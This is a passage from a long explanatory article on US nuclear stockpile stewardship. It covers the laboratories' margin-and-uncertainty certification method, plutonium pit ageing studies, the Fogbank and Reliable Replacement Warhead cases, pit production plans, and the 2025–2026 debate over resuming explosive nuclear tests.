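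In its audit, published in February 2006, GAO found that Los Alamos and Livermore calculated and combined uncertainties differently. Livermore officials showed the auditors a single ratio for the primary yield of one warhead, but conceded that their way of combining the uncertainties had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio, partly because doing so might make the Department of Defense think QMU was more formal than it was. Sandia said the other two laboratories had left it out of the work, while they maintained that Sandia did not need QMU because it could test its components.

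GAO also criticised NNSA's management of QMU. NNSA had told Congress that QMU was 10% complete at the end of fiscal year 2004 and would be finished in 2010, but officials could not explain how they had measured the 10%. GAO recommended that the three laboratories agree on a written technical description of the method and that NNSA set clearer milestones. NNSA accepted that it needed a common approach and better planning, but said it had already implemented QMU effectively and that GAO exaggerated the differences between the laboratories.

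NNSA and Livermore also defended some of the differences, arguing that an answer is more believable if two laboratories reach it by different methods. The National Research Council committee agreed that competing methods could be useful. But it had seen no organised attempt to compare them at any of the laboratories, so it was unclear whether the methods led to the same answer.

NNSA's Science Council, another group of advisers, had raised a more basic problem in 2004. It expected QMU to produce an overall probability that the nuclear package would work, but had seen no evidence that anyone could calculate one, even in principle. The laboratories replied that they were not trying to calculate one. They checked separately at each gate that the margin was greater than the uncertainty.

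This avoids false precision, but it leaves out how small risks add up. If a warhead had 20 independent gates and a 99.87% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all 20 would be about 97%. Real gates are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The National Research Council committee said that a valid margin and uncertainty for each failure mode were not enough, and wanted the laboratories to study how the gates affect one another.

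### Physics missing from the codes

The National Research Council's *Summary* calls QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and recommends that the laboratories use it more. The committee thought a more mature version could, in principle, help certify a new design close enough to tested ones. But it found serious problems in how the laboratories estimated U.

To estimate the uncertainty, U, the laboratories mostly varied the inputs to their codes and recorded how much the results changed. In the examples the committee saw, analysts treated every value within a chosen range as equally likely, so the spread of results depends on how wide they make the ranges and how many inputs they vary. The method also assumes that a code with imperfect physics still responds correctly when its inputs change.

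This assumption fails for the heated pan, where the engineer's model left out boiling. If the engineer varies the hob's power by 10% either way, the model predicts between 110°C and 130°C after ten minutes. The true temperature, 100°C, is outside that range, and the engineer has no warning that the model is incomplete.

The committee found such gaps in the weapons codes, which left out some physical processes that scientists already thought might matter and represented others only crudely. Even the fastest computers could not run the best models in enough detail to remove numerical errors. The laboratories did not estimate these errors separately, so they could mistake a problem with the calculation for a problem with the physics and spend money on the wrong research.

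Comparing the codes with experiments can reveal the combined effect of such errors, but only for tested cases. The committee knew of no reliable way to tell how similar a new problem is to the tested ones, or whether the code's error will be about the same size, so experts have to judge both.

### Probabilistic alternatives

Raymond Orbach, the under secretary of energy for science, presented the committee with concerns about the laboratories' use of QMU. One proposal was to calculate full probability distributions and use them directly, for instance by measuring how much they overlap. This could avoid having to choose a single value for M or U. The committee thought the idea worth exploring but doubted that the laboratories had enough computing power to apply it in full. It also saw no obvious link between the proposed measures of overlap and confidence that a warhead would pass a gate.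 If the laboratories guessed the input distributions, the shape of the output would partly reflect their guesses.

Other researchers looked for guarantees that do not depend on the shape of the distribution. McDiarmid's inequality, a theorem in probability, uses only the largest change that each input can cause in the output. It sets an upper limit on the probability that the output will be far from its average, because many independent inputs are unlikely to all push the output far in the same direction.

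Wallstrom, who worked at Los Alamos, showed that this helps only if there are many important inputs. To limit the failure probability to ε, the theorem requires a margin of at least √((2/n) ln(1/ε)) times the greatest possible error, where n is the effective number of independent inputs. For ε = 0.5%, this required margin is smaller than the greatest possible error only if n is greater than 10.6.

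In the computer models Wallstrom had examined, n was often only three or four, because a few inputs caused most of the uncertainty. With n = 4, the theorem requires a margin at least 63% larger than the greatest possible error, although a margin equal to that error would be enough to make failure impossible. Wallstrom added that many systems could not achieve even this smaller margin. Engineers then have to make assumptions about how likely the large errors are, which brings back the problem of the distribution's shape.

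### The defence of expert judgement

Some designers feared that QMU would replace their judgement with statistics. Younger ones worried that they would have to search endlessly for exact answers to badly posed questions. Laboratory officials assured GAO that they still relied heavily on experts, who decided which failure modes to list and where to set many of the thresholds. Eardley and colleagues found that experts also remained free to decide what ratio was large enough.

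The best argument for this arrangement is that a formula cannot do these jobs with so little data. QMU still relies on judgement, but divides it into parts that a reviewer can examine. A reviewer who disagrees with a designer's overall verdict may have little to say about it, but can ask for the evidence behind a particular threshold or value of U.

Pilch and colleagues also warned that a decision-maker who sees only a list of M/U values cannot tell how much of each U comes from measurement and how much from opinion. They wanted decision-makers to be shown the gaps in the evidence and to treat the ratios as one input among several.

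The National Research Council committee thought that outsiders could check the laboratories' approach but could not analyse the results themselves, because most of the necessary expertise was inside the weapons community. It therefore favoured reviews by the rival laboratory, which had its own codes and methods. Such reviews can catch one laboratory's mistakes, but they are less likely to catch errors in assumptions that both laboratories share.

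### Unknown failure modes

M/U gives no information about a cliff that nobody has listed. Goodwin and Juzaitis called unknown problems the most daunting, and wrote that history suggested a major surprise in the stockpile every few years. They proposed using outside advisers and red teams that could do their own work to look for such problems. They also wanted the laboratories to explain the surprises in old nuclear tests and add the causes to the watch list.

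Eardley and colleagues did not want this worry to stop the programme. They argued that anyone could invoke "unknown unknowns" against every method short of resuming tests, and that by then designers understood almost everything about warhead design at least qualitatively. They saw a larger danger in older designers retiring without passing on their knowledge, and recommended a searchable database of failed and abnormal tests for new designers to study in training.

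Their argument is a persuasive reason to keep working, but it does not show that the watch lists were complete. They conceded that the laboratories might have missed a failure mode, and separately estimated that about 2% of nuclear tests had surprised the experts. The cruise missile warhead that failed its cold test is another reason not to assume the lists were complete.

An incomplete list can even lead a laboratory to make a warhead worse. The National Research Council committee warned that a laboratory that increased the margin at one gate might cause a different kind of failure that it was not checking for. For example, a change that increases a primary's yield margin would improve the ratio for yield, but it could also make the warhead more dangerous by weakening the primary's one-point safety.

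Pilch and colleagues suggested testing the codes over wider ranges than the evidence supports, to look for unexpected cliffs. This can find a cliff that is already in the code's physics but outside the range analysts normally examine, though not one that depends on physics the code leaves out. Eardley and colleagues therefore wanted the laboratories to continue some independent research, including on parts of the warhead with high ratios, so that somebody could recognise a new problem.

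In 2007 the laboratories had not yet applied QMU to most of the gates they knew about. The annual assessment that year explicitly used it for only one measure per warhead, whether the primary would produce enough energy to drive the secondary. A Sandia representative told the committee that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". The committee asked the laboratories to report margins and uncertainties for every gate they judged critical.

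## Ageing, refurbished and new warheads, 2004 to 2026

The laboratories calculate margins for a particular design, but stored warheads slowly become different from the ones that worked in nuclear tests. Besides the decay of plutonium, NNSA lists ageing explosives and other organic parts, corroding metals, and defects that inspectors discover later. Engineers also replace some parts, and the new ones may differ from the old.

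Designers expected the weapons to serve for 15 to 20 years, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* reported that the oldest pits in the stockpile date from 1978. The country has made very few since 1989. GAO noted in 2024 that the pits were older than those in the underground tests had been when tested. The test archive therefore contains no direct evidence about how a primary works with plutonium this old.

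### Surveillance

Each year, staff at the Pantex Plant in Texas take apart a random sample of warheads to check their condition. Coggeshall (2021), in *Weapons surveillance*, describes two rounds of checks. Inspectors first examine the outside of each component and use imaging systems to look inside, which leaves the parts fit to return to the stockpile. They then choose a few weapons for destructive tests, which reveal more.

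A Los Alamos engineer told Coggeshall that the sample gives a 90% chance of detecting, within two years, a defect that affects 10% of the stockpile. If 10% of a large group of warheads have a defect, the chance that n randomly chosen warheads all lack it is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 10% when n reaches 22. Inspectors would therefore need to examine about 11 warheads a year. If the defect affected only 1% of the group, the chance of finding it in 22 warheads would be 20%.

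Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread problems but poor at finding rare ones. Ageing should be one of the easier problems to find, because it affects every warhead of a similar age. But inspectors also have to recognise the change and work out whether it matters.

For parts that Sandia designed, that job begins with an engineer responsible for evaluating the weapon. If the engineer thinks an anomaly could affect safety or reliability, he or she opens a "significant finding investigation" and brings in specialists, according to Sandia Lab News. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Resolution of Significant Finding Investigation Recommendations* (2008) explains that the investigators must identify the cause and document what the laboratories will do about it. They can test more switches if one is suspect. They can also measure the metal in a pit, but they need the simulation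 codes to estimate how a change would affect the yield.

### How plutonium ages

When a plutonium atom decays, it usually emits a helium nucleus and knocks neighbouring atoms out of place. Over the years, helium collects in bubbles and other decay products build up. GAO explains that these changes could affect the metal's strength and the way a pit compresses, and so reduce the primary's yield. But many of the displaced atoms move back, and this partly repairs the metal in a process called annealing.

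Scientists speed up the damage so that they don't have to wait decades to see which effect is stronger. They add plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as the main isotope. In the mixture that Los Alamos describes, damage accumulates 16 times as fast as normal, so four years in the laboratory represent 64 years in a warhead.

The repair does not speed up by the same factor. A sample that receives 64 years' worth of damage in four years has had only four years to heal. Scientists try to compensate by keeping samples at different temperatures, and they check the results against naturally aged plutonium. GAO reported in 2024 that the oldest naturally aged plutonium was 65 years old, while the artificially aged samples represented 150 years or more, so the results for the later decades cannot be checked this way.

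### The 2006 lifetime estimates

In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), a review of this work for JASON, concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years and that the laboratories had clear remedies for the others.

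The laboratories had combined results from old nuclear tests of pits of various ages, experiments on new and aged plutonium, and simulations of primaries with aged plutonium. Some of the test measurements were accurate to within 1 to 3%, and Hemley and colleagues found no sign in them that ageing would do harm within a century. The change in the plutonium's composition, which scientists can calculate with confidence, would by itself take several hundred to more than a thousand years to use up a warhead's margin.

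Hemley and colleagues had more trouble with changes in the metal's structure. Radiation makes some reactor metals swell as tiny cavities form inside them, but only after a delay. Finding no such swelling in aged plutonium was therefore reassuring but not conclusive. They also had a theoretical reason to think it would never start, because damage tends to make this form of plutonium denser. They were less sure about strength. Aged plutonium was stronger in slow tests under ordinary conditions, but nobody knew what this meant for an implosion.

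To turn such changes into a lifetime, the laboratories used QMU and defined the end of a pit's life as the moment when the margin no longer exceeds the uncertainty. Suppose the margin starts at M₀ and shrinks by S units a year, while the uncertainty stays at U₀. The lifetime T is then

T = (M₀ − U₀)/S.

In an invented example, a warhead has a margin of 30 units and an uncertainty of 10, and loses 0.1 units of margin a year. It lasts 200 years before its margin falls to the level of the uncertainty. A warhead with a margin of 12 and the same uncertainty and rate of loss lasts only 20 years. How long a pit lasts therefore depends on the weapon it is in as well as on the plutonium.

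A small margin also makes the estimated lifetime more sensitive to how uncertainties are combined. If the rate of loss is uncertain by 0.1 units a year, this adds a second uncertainty that grows over time. Adding the two uncertainties reduces the lifetime of the low-margin warhead from 20 years to 10. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares reduces it only to about 18. Hemley and colleagues warned that different ways of handling errors would give different answers for such weapons, and they considered ageing secondary to managing margins.

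### JASON's later reviews

By 2019 scientists had measured age-related changes in naturally and artificially aged plutonium. JASON reviewed the subject again in a short letter, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to the Senate. JASON found no impending problem but warned that the codes might not be valid for aged pits. It also criticised the laboratories for giving ageing research too little priority, and urged the government to restore pit production "as expeditiously as possible". NNSA agreed, and in 2021 it began a ten-year research plan that GAO estimates will cost about $1 billion.

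JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), which summarizes a review at the plan's halfway point, reports gradual changes in the plutonium but says they do not call current weapons performance into question. The laboratories should have new estimates of each weapon's margin and uncertainty, as a function of pit age, by fiscal year 2030.

JASON also warned against relying too heavily on new statistical analyses of old data, because the analyses could involve many variables and the data came from work that was not designed to isolate particular effects. In the old nuclear tests, for example, an older pit may also have come from a different design or production run, so a difference in yield might not be due to age. JASON wanted rigorous outside review of any such analysis, and subcritical experiments with the new instruments in Nevada before fiscal year 2030 if possible, or by 2035 at the latest. Scorpius,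 which will take the X-ray pictures, is not due until fiscal year 2033, so the 2030 estimates will probably not be able to use it.

### The 2026 argument over pit production

NNSA first tried to withhold the summary, then released it in August 2026, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). By then the agency was trying to speed up pit production. Its established goal was 80 pits a year, 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. Los Alamos had made only 31 pits for the stockpile between 2007 and 2011, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026).

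Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, set out the faster plan to a House subcommittee in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026). He said Los Alamos would expand its capability to make at least 100 pits by the end of 2028 and later more than 60 a year. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that a draft environmental study that month considered up to 80 a year at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River, though the official goal did not change. In October NNSA set the budget for Savannah River's main building at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

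In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argued that JASON's findings do not support a requirement for 80 pits a year, let alone 205. They thought rushing would endanger workers, raise costs and encourage an arms race. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Explosive Cores for Nuclear Weapons Unnecessary, Scientists Say*, Spaulding had also argued that the new pits are mainly for new weapons, and that NNSA should first look into reusing the thousands of pits in its reserve.

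Williams hardly relied on ageing to argue for faster pit production. In the testimony, Williams said more pits were essential to meet military requirements and pointed to the growing threat from Russia and China. NNSA has also argued that federal law requires it to pursue 80 pits a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*. Evidence that old pits still work does not rebut either argument.

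There is also a technical case for production. A new factory takes many years to build, so if the laboratories found a serious ageing problem in 2040, it would be too late to start building one. Reserve pits might not help, because they may be as old as the ones they replace. JASON still recommended establishing production in 2026, as an option in case of future problems, but its summary gave no number of pits.

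The number of pits needed each year depends heavily on how long pits last. Suppose that full production starts in 2035 and NNSA replaces the pits in all 3,882 warheads that Physics Today counted in an earlier stockpile. At 80 a year, this would take about 49 years, and the last pits from 1989 would be about 95 years old when replaced. That is soon enough if pits last a century, but NNSA has said they last about 80 years, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 19*. To replace every pit by that age, the plants would have to make about 114 a year. At 205 a year, they would finish when the last old pits were about 65.

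Ageing is therefore a good reason to restore production, and under NNSA's more cautious estimate of pit lifetime, it could justify making more than 80 pits a year. It does not explain making 205 a year or the hurry to make 100 by 2028, unless the laboratories find a fault that affects many warheads at once. New pits would also add some uncertainty, because they come from new production lines and no nuclear test has included one.

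### Fogbank and the refurbished W76

The refurbishment of the W76, a submarine missile warhead, showed how hard it can be to remake an old part. The warhead contains a classified material code-named Fogbank, which NNSA had last made in the 1980s. When NNSA needed more, it no longer knew how to make the material. According to a GAO report quoted by Fox News, NNSA had kept few records, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left.

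NNSA had foreseen the risk and planned for it, but GAO found that NNSA did not carry out the plan effectively. The first refurbished W76 was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and NNSA spent $69 million on the Fogbank problems. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA described the difficulties as normal for a complex new production line. It said it had solved them and that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

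Even if the new Fogbank is better than the old, the laboratories have to show, as with any remade part, that the differences have no important effect. Poor records make this harder. If the old Fogbank had an important property that nobody thought to measure, a new batch could pass every check and still behave differently in an explosion. Using another material would have avoided the need to recover the lost recipe, but it would probably have changed the tested warhead more.

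One precaution is to examine the manufacturing process as well as the product. In November 2026 NNSA approved production of an alloy that the country had not made for 20 years. The alloy is used in radiation cases, which enclose essential components of a weapon. Before the approval, experts from Livermore and Los Alamos evaluated both the process and the finished material, according to NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). If the process differs, the product may also differ in ways that their measurements would miss.

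The laboratories also have to judge changes that they make on purpose. JASON's 2019 letter listed ways to compensate for ageing. One was to adjust the boost gas, which the laboratories had already done or were doing for the primaries in the stockpile. Modifying the high explosive could also help, but JASON advised care because such changes may make a warhead less like the tested designs that support its certification.

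### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

Congress began funding the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) in 2004, on the reasoning that if every refurbishment adds small differences, it might be safer to start again with a design that tolerates them. The new warheads would have larger margins and be easier to make and maintain, and the laboratories would certify them without nuclear tests. When appropriators funded the programme for 2006, they required any new design to stay within the parameters that past tests had validated.

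NNSA chose a design from Livermore in March 2007. The military had relaxed its demand for a high yield at a low weight, so the designers could start from tested devices and increase the energy of the primary. The National Research Council committee that evaluated QMU in 2007 and 2008 also considered whether the laboratories could certify such a warhead.

The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that a new warhead could in principle be certified without a nuclear test if its design was "close" enough to tested ones. It noted that the United States had used the Hiroshima bomb without first testing the design. But designers in 1945 could predict yield only to within a factor of two, and an error of that size in a modern primary could keep the secondary from igniting.

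The committee expected the laboratories to show explicitly that the design was close to tested ones. It had to rely on well-understood physics and engineering and resemble successful test devices in key ways, with new experiments covering any gaps. The margin at each critical step should be about three or more times the uncertainty. Any change should also move the design away from known cliffs, where performance drops sharply, so a small change toward a cliff could be worse than a larger change away from one.

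It strongly preferred interpolation to extrapolation. A primary between two successful designs is a safer choice than one beyond them, because physics that the codes leave out is less likely to appear for the first time. The working rule for certifying a new warhead without testing it is that the design must stay within the range that past tests cover.

### Measuring closeness

The rule is hard to apply because a warhead has many properties. The committee found that the laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness and recommended that they look for one. It suggested adapting existing statistical measures, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how properties usually vary together.

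Suppose that two properties of past designs have a correlation r, and that a new design differs from the average by a standard deviations in the first and b in the second. The distance d is given by

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²).

If r is 0.8, a design that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both properties has a distance of 1.6. A design that is 1.5 above average in one and 1.5 below in the other has a distance of 4.7. The second design would look like an interpolation if each property were checked separately, because both are within the usual range, but few past designs, if any, had this combination.

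Such a measure still does not show where a small change would sharply reduce performance, and it includes only the properties that designers choose to list. It would omit an unrecorded property of a material like Fogbank. The committee accepted that closeness would always depend substantially on expert judgement. It proposed checking any definition of "close enough" against past warhead anomalies and the changes that fixed them. A definition is too loose if it would have approved a change that later caused a failure.

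The committee also criticised the plan for certifying Livermore's design. The plan assumed that nearly all of its six major implosion experiments and about 6 to 10 smaller ones would succeed. The committee suggested adding an experiment that the designers expected to behave abnormally. If the codes correctly predicted the abnormal behaviour, that would be stronger evidence than another success. The committee also wanted reviewers from outside the project, perhaps including retired designers and British experts, to use their own codes and to start early enough to influence the design.

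The laboratories never had to complete the argument, because Congress refused further funding in 2008 and the Obama administration ended the work in 2009. The American Physical Society reported that the 2006 findings on plutonium had already cast doubt on the need for the warhead. Sidney Drell, a physicist who had led JASON's 1995 study of testing, and the former ambassador James Goodby argued that untested designs could hardly be more reliable than an arsenal based on more than 1,000 tests.

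### The W87-1 and later designs

NNSA has since returned to planning new warheads. The W87-1, for the Sentinel land-based missile, is officially a modification of the existing W87 warhead, but it will need newly made pits. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) shows that the W87-1 had entered development engineering, the stage before preparation for production. Williams expects the first finished warhead in the early 2030s. Liang cites an official estimate from fiscal year 2023 that put the programme's cost at $15.9 billion.

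The W93, for submarine missiles, is about to enter development engineering, and production should start in the mid-2030s. Liang also found signs in the fiscal year 2027 budget of three more designs, including an air-delivered weapon probably meant for deeply buried targets. Williams said a new team intends to demonstrate "novel systems" within two years and deliver a usable weapon within another two.

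A tight schedule makes the rule harder to follow, because it leaves less time for the outside review and extra experiments that the RRW committee wanted. A weapon with a new delivery system could still use a nuclear package with a well-tested design. Outsiders cannot check whether a given weapon does, because the details that would show how close each design is to past tests are classified.

In *Dealing with a debacle*, Asplund and von Hippel (2023) worried that warheads with new pits might depart from tested designs and lead to demands for explosive tests. Staying close to tested designs would weaken the technical case for such demands but also limit what the laboratories can build.

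## The dispute over resuming explosive tests, 2019 to 2026

Some critics of stockpile stewardship think the warheads already differ too much from the tested designs, even before the laboratories build anything new. They made this technical argument before President Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests, and it does not depend on his reasons for the order.

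### The case that confidence is eroding

In 2019 John Hopkins and David Sharp, two senior scientists at Los Alamos, set out the argument in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They accepted that stewardship had taught scientists a great deal about how warheads work, but argued that ageing, refurbishment and deliberate modifications had changed the warheads since they were tested, and that nobody could determine decisively whether the changes mattered without new tests. Many older designs pack as much yield as possible into a small, light package, so a small defect can seriously impair their performance. Several changes that look harmless separately may also cause a problem together.

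They argued that the moratorium makes expert judgement more important while removing the best means of correcting it. It also shifts the standard of proof from "decisive, direct evidence of proper performance" to "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance". No problem since the 1990s had required a test, but this did not reassure them, because only tests had revealed some earlier faults. They also argued that the laboratories could not simply retire every warhead with an anomaly, because the country could end up with whichever weapons happened to deteriorate least.

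Hopkins and Sharp asked how anyone would know that a code had become good enough to predict how a warhead would perform, without claiming that no code ever could. Experiments on separate parts provide some confidence, but in their view only a track record of correct predictions could justify using simulations in place of nuclear tests. Nobody can build that record without testing. They called the result "uncontrolled risk".

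Meeting this standard would take a large test programme. To show with 95% confidence that a code is right at least 90% of the time, scientists would need 29 correct predictions in a row (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%). At the rate of the last decade of testing, one stockpiled weapon type a year, this would take 29 years. Precise comparisons of predicted and measured yields might reduce the number of tests needed. The testing era did not meet the standard either, because designers had to keep recalibrating their codes to match the results. Hopkins and Sharp identified a real gap in the evidence, but a few new tests would not close it.

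### Schneider's charges and Miller's reply

Former Pentagon official Mark Schneider, of the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, made a broader case for testing in September 2025. He compared stewardship to fielding new aircraft that nobody had ever flown. George Miller replied in a November 2025 paper that the refurbished warheads are no more "new" than a refurbished 1980s Chevrolet, and that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time. A manufacturer can also fly the finished aircraft many times in normal use, which was never possible with warheads. Schneider's comparison is stronger for a new warhead design than for an old one with replacement parts.

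Schneider also repeated Hopkins and Sharp's claim that nobody had shown they could predict how the warheads would perform in their current state. Miller replied that the laboratories make such predictions regularly. They measure some effects of ageing directly, study others in scaled experiments, and compare old materials with new ones. This work supports predictions about particular changes, but Hopkins and Sharp doubted whether anyone could check a prediction about the whole warhead.

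Miller answers that doubt better, writing that in every case so far the risk from ageing has been minimal and similar in many respects to the risk from the compromises engineers once made to test a stockpiled weapon. A new test would need compromises too, so it would replace one small difference between the tested weapon and the stockpiled one with another. The argument works only if the laboratories have found all the changes that matter.

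Schneider's second charge was that certification had become "a quasi-political exercise" and that the laboratories had acquired vested interests. Miller, who took part in the annual assessment as a laboratory director, remembers intense scrutiny at every step by reviewers who had done their own calculations. *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (Trachtenberg, 2026), the record of a symposium held in December 2025, contains some evidence of political pressure in an earlier decision. In it, the former Pentagon official Franklin Miller says that he and the laboratory directors wanted the test ban treaty debated in the 1990s to allow very low-yield tests. By his account, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary threatened the directors with massive budget cuts unless they supported a zero-yield treaty, and "they caved". Franklin Miller is recalling an argument he lost, and it concerned a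 treaty rather than the condition of a warhead. He accepts the laboratories' current judgement that no test is necessary.

The two sides also disagreed about money. Schneider claimed that one year's budget for the National Ignition Facility would pay for enough testing to assure the stockpile and even allow new weapons. George Miller put the facility's operating budget at about $400 million a year. The 1985 testing budget was $548 million, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, which is half of what NNSA now spends on research, testing and engineering. Miller expected a return to testing to cost considerably more than that and to "decimate" the existing programme. However, the 1985 budget paid for a full year of testing, and the few demonstration tests Schneider had also suggested should cost less. Thomas Scheber, another former Pentagon official at the symposium, proposed a separate fund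 so that preparations would not take money from stewardship.

Schneider blamed the slow and expensive refurbishment of warheads on the lack of tests, while Miller blamed it on the production plants and a loss of urgency. Miller recalled joining a design group in 1974 whose new secondary did not perform as expected. Under his leadership, the group designed, built and successfully tested a completely different one in about four months. He credits good organisation, capable plants and a willingness to take risks. But designers could take those risks partly because a test would expose their mistakes, so his story also gives some support to Schneider's view.

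### Overconfidence

In March 1992, six months before the last test, Miller told a House panel that the country would not be ready for much tighter limits on testing until it had other ways to ensure that its weapons were reliable and to prevent the loss of expertise and judgement. He now thinks stewardship has provided them. His change of mind is consistent with his 1992 condition, though he also spent years running programmes meant to satisfy it.

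Miller still sees serious risks. He says that the production plants are fragile and that the skills needed for major changes to warheads have atrophied. He thinks the main risk at the laboratories is overconfidence, because the people who judge the stockpile may not recognise the limits of their knowledge. Designers in the testing era sometimes discovered those limits when a device failed.

He thinks a few demonstration tests would not help, because they would probably succeed and might make the designers more overconfident. He concedes that a large test programme could deal with the problem if designers attempted difficult new concepts and were free to fail, but he considers it unnecessary and too expensive. The laboratories therefore need another source of unwelcome results.

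In the essay collection *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025), Kim Budil, the director of Livermore, suggests that research such as the fusion experiments at the National Ignition Facility helps scientists stay humble by putting them in direct contact with complex data. The failed ignition campaign of 2009 to 2012 supports her, since it exposed mistakes that the scientists had not anticipated. But a scientist may learn to distrust simulations of a fusion capsule and still trust a warhead code too much.

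Miller also recommends a mandatory outside review of the whole basis for confidence in the stockpile, with access to the classified data. He says the last one was in 1999. The National Research Council's later evaluation of QMU covered only part of the subject. John Browne, who directed Los Alamos from 1997 to 2003, had made a similar suggestion in response to Hopkins and Sharp. In *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, he agreed that testing would increase technical confidence, but thought it might lead other countries to test and that the United States should test only if absolutely necessary. An outside review would address some of the critics' concerns without that risk, although its members would still have to judge the warheads without new test data.

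### Would a test settle a known doubt?

A test is easiest to justify when there is a specific doubt that no other experiment can resolve. Scheber gave two possible examples at the symposium. One warhead type still in the stockpile failed a nuclear test before 1992, and he said nobody had ever explained why. The laboratories changed its design and servicing, but the moratorium prevented them from confirming the repair. Another warhead had a movable part that let its users choose between different outputs. When doubts arose about the part, the laboratories disabled it rather than repair it and test the repair.

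The movable part shows that the moratorium can deprive the military of a useful option, but disabling the part also removed the doubt. The unexplained failure is a better candidate for a test, because if the modified warhead worked in the same conditions, that would be direct evidence for the repair. However, Scheber said he had not had access to details of warhead reliability for some years. Miller writes that the laboratories have since explained many old anomalies, and outsiders cannot tell whether this failure was one of them. No laboratory director is publicly known to have asked for a test.

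Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues that tests with yields of just a few hundred tons would give high confidence in a refurbished primary. He cites the 1995 JASON study, but that study found tests of up to 500 tons useful only if they continued indefinitely.

New weapons may raise doubts that the annual assessment does not cover. Payne (2026), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?*, accepts the assessments but points out that they apply only to the existing stockpile. He wants the government to decide which weapons it will need to deter future threats, and then ask whether any of them require a test. His answer is "it depends". The need for tests is therefore partly a policy choice, since the government can reduce that need by choosing designs close to those already tested.

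### What a few successful tests would show

Five successful tests cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 45% if warheads fail independently. But ageing or a design error could affect every warhead of a type, and a few tests can reveal much more about a shared fault than about independent failures.

Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a warhead type has such a fault. If the fault would make every warhead fail, one successful test rules it out. If it would make only half of them fail, and a sound warhead always works, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the fault is still there after n successes:

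P = (0.1 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.9).

This is about 5.3% after one success and 1.4% after three, so even one test can be informative. That is a good argument for testing when experts suspect a particular shared fault.

However, the formula assumes that the test would trigger the fault. If the fault appears only in extreme cold, a successful test at room temperature leaves the chance at 10%. The cruise missile warhead that failed its cold test in the 1980s had already succeeded in other tests. Engineers may not know which test conditions would reveal an unknown fault.

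### The order to test

On 29 October 2025, Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Department of Defense, to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said the process would begin immediately. Goodman and Mallin note that the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals, had already recommended a return to testing.

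Officials explained the order in different ways. Trump said he gave it because other countries were testing. Vice President J.D. Vance said the country sometimes had to test its arsenal to make sure it worked. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said the plans involved "system tests" without nuclear explosions. Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says* (2025) described such tests as already routine. An immediate explosive test was not realistic. According to *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, the Biden administration had aimed to be able to test within 36 months of a decision. On that schedule, an order in October 2025 would lead to a test in late 2028.

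A test might serve a political purpose even if the laboratories learned nothing from it, such as showing resolve or pressing Russia and China to stop their own tests. Franklin Miller thought the United States should choose its weapons programmes for its own reasons, not because Russia or China had them. Experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to respond with their own tests and catch up on nuclear knowledge. China could gain the most, since it has conducted fewer than one-twentieth as many tests as the United States.

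Schneider and Payne reject this argument. They say that countries arm themselves for their own purposes, and that the United States cannot provoke Russia and China into tests they are already conducting. But the tests Schneider and Payne describe are small and secret. An open US test could still lead either country to test at much higher yields, from which it would learn more.

### The allegation against China

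The evidence for those secret tests is in dispute. Admiral Richard Correll, who became head of Strategic Command, told Congress in October 2025 that neither China nor Russia had conducted a nuclear explosive test. Within days, Senator Tom Cotton said the CIA believed both had.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, made a more specific accusation at a disarmament conference in Geneva. He said China had conducted an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons. He accused China of hiding its tests by "decoupling", setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, said decoupling could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40 or more. A signal that would normally indicate 5 tons could then come from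 an explosion of 100 to 200 tons. Yeaw acknowledged that the United States could not work out the yield from the seismic data, but said he had seen other evidence that the 2020 event was a nuclear test.

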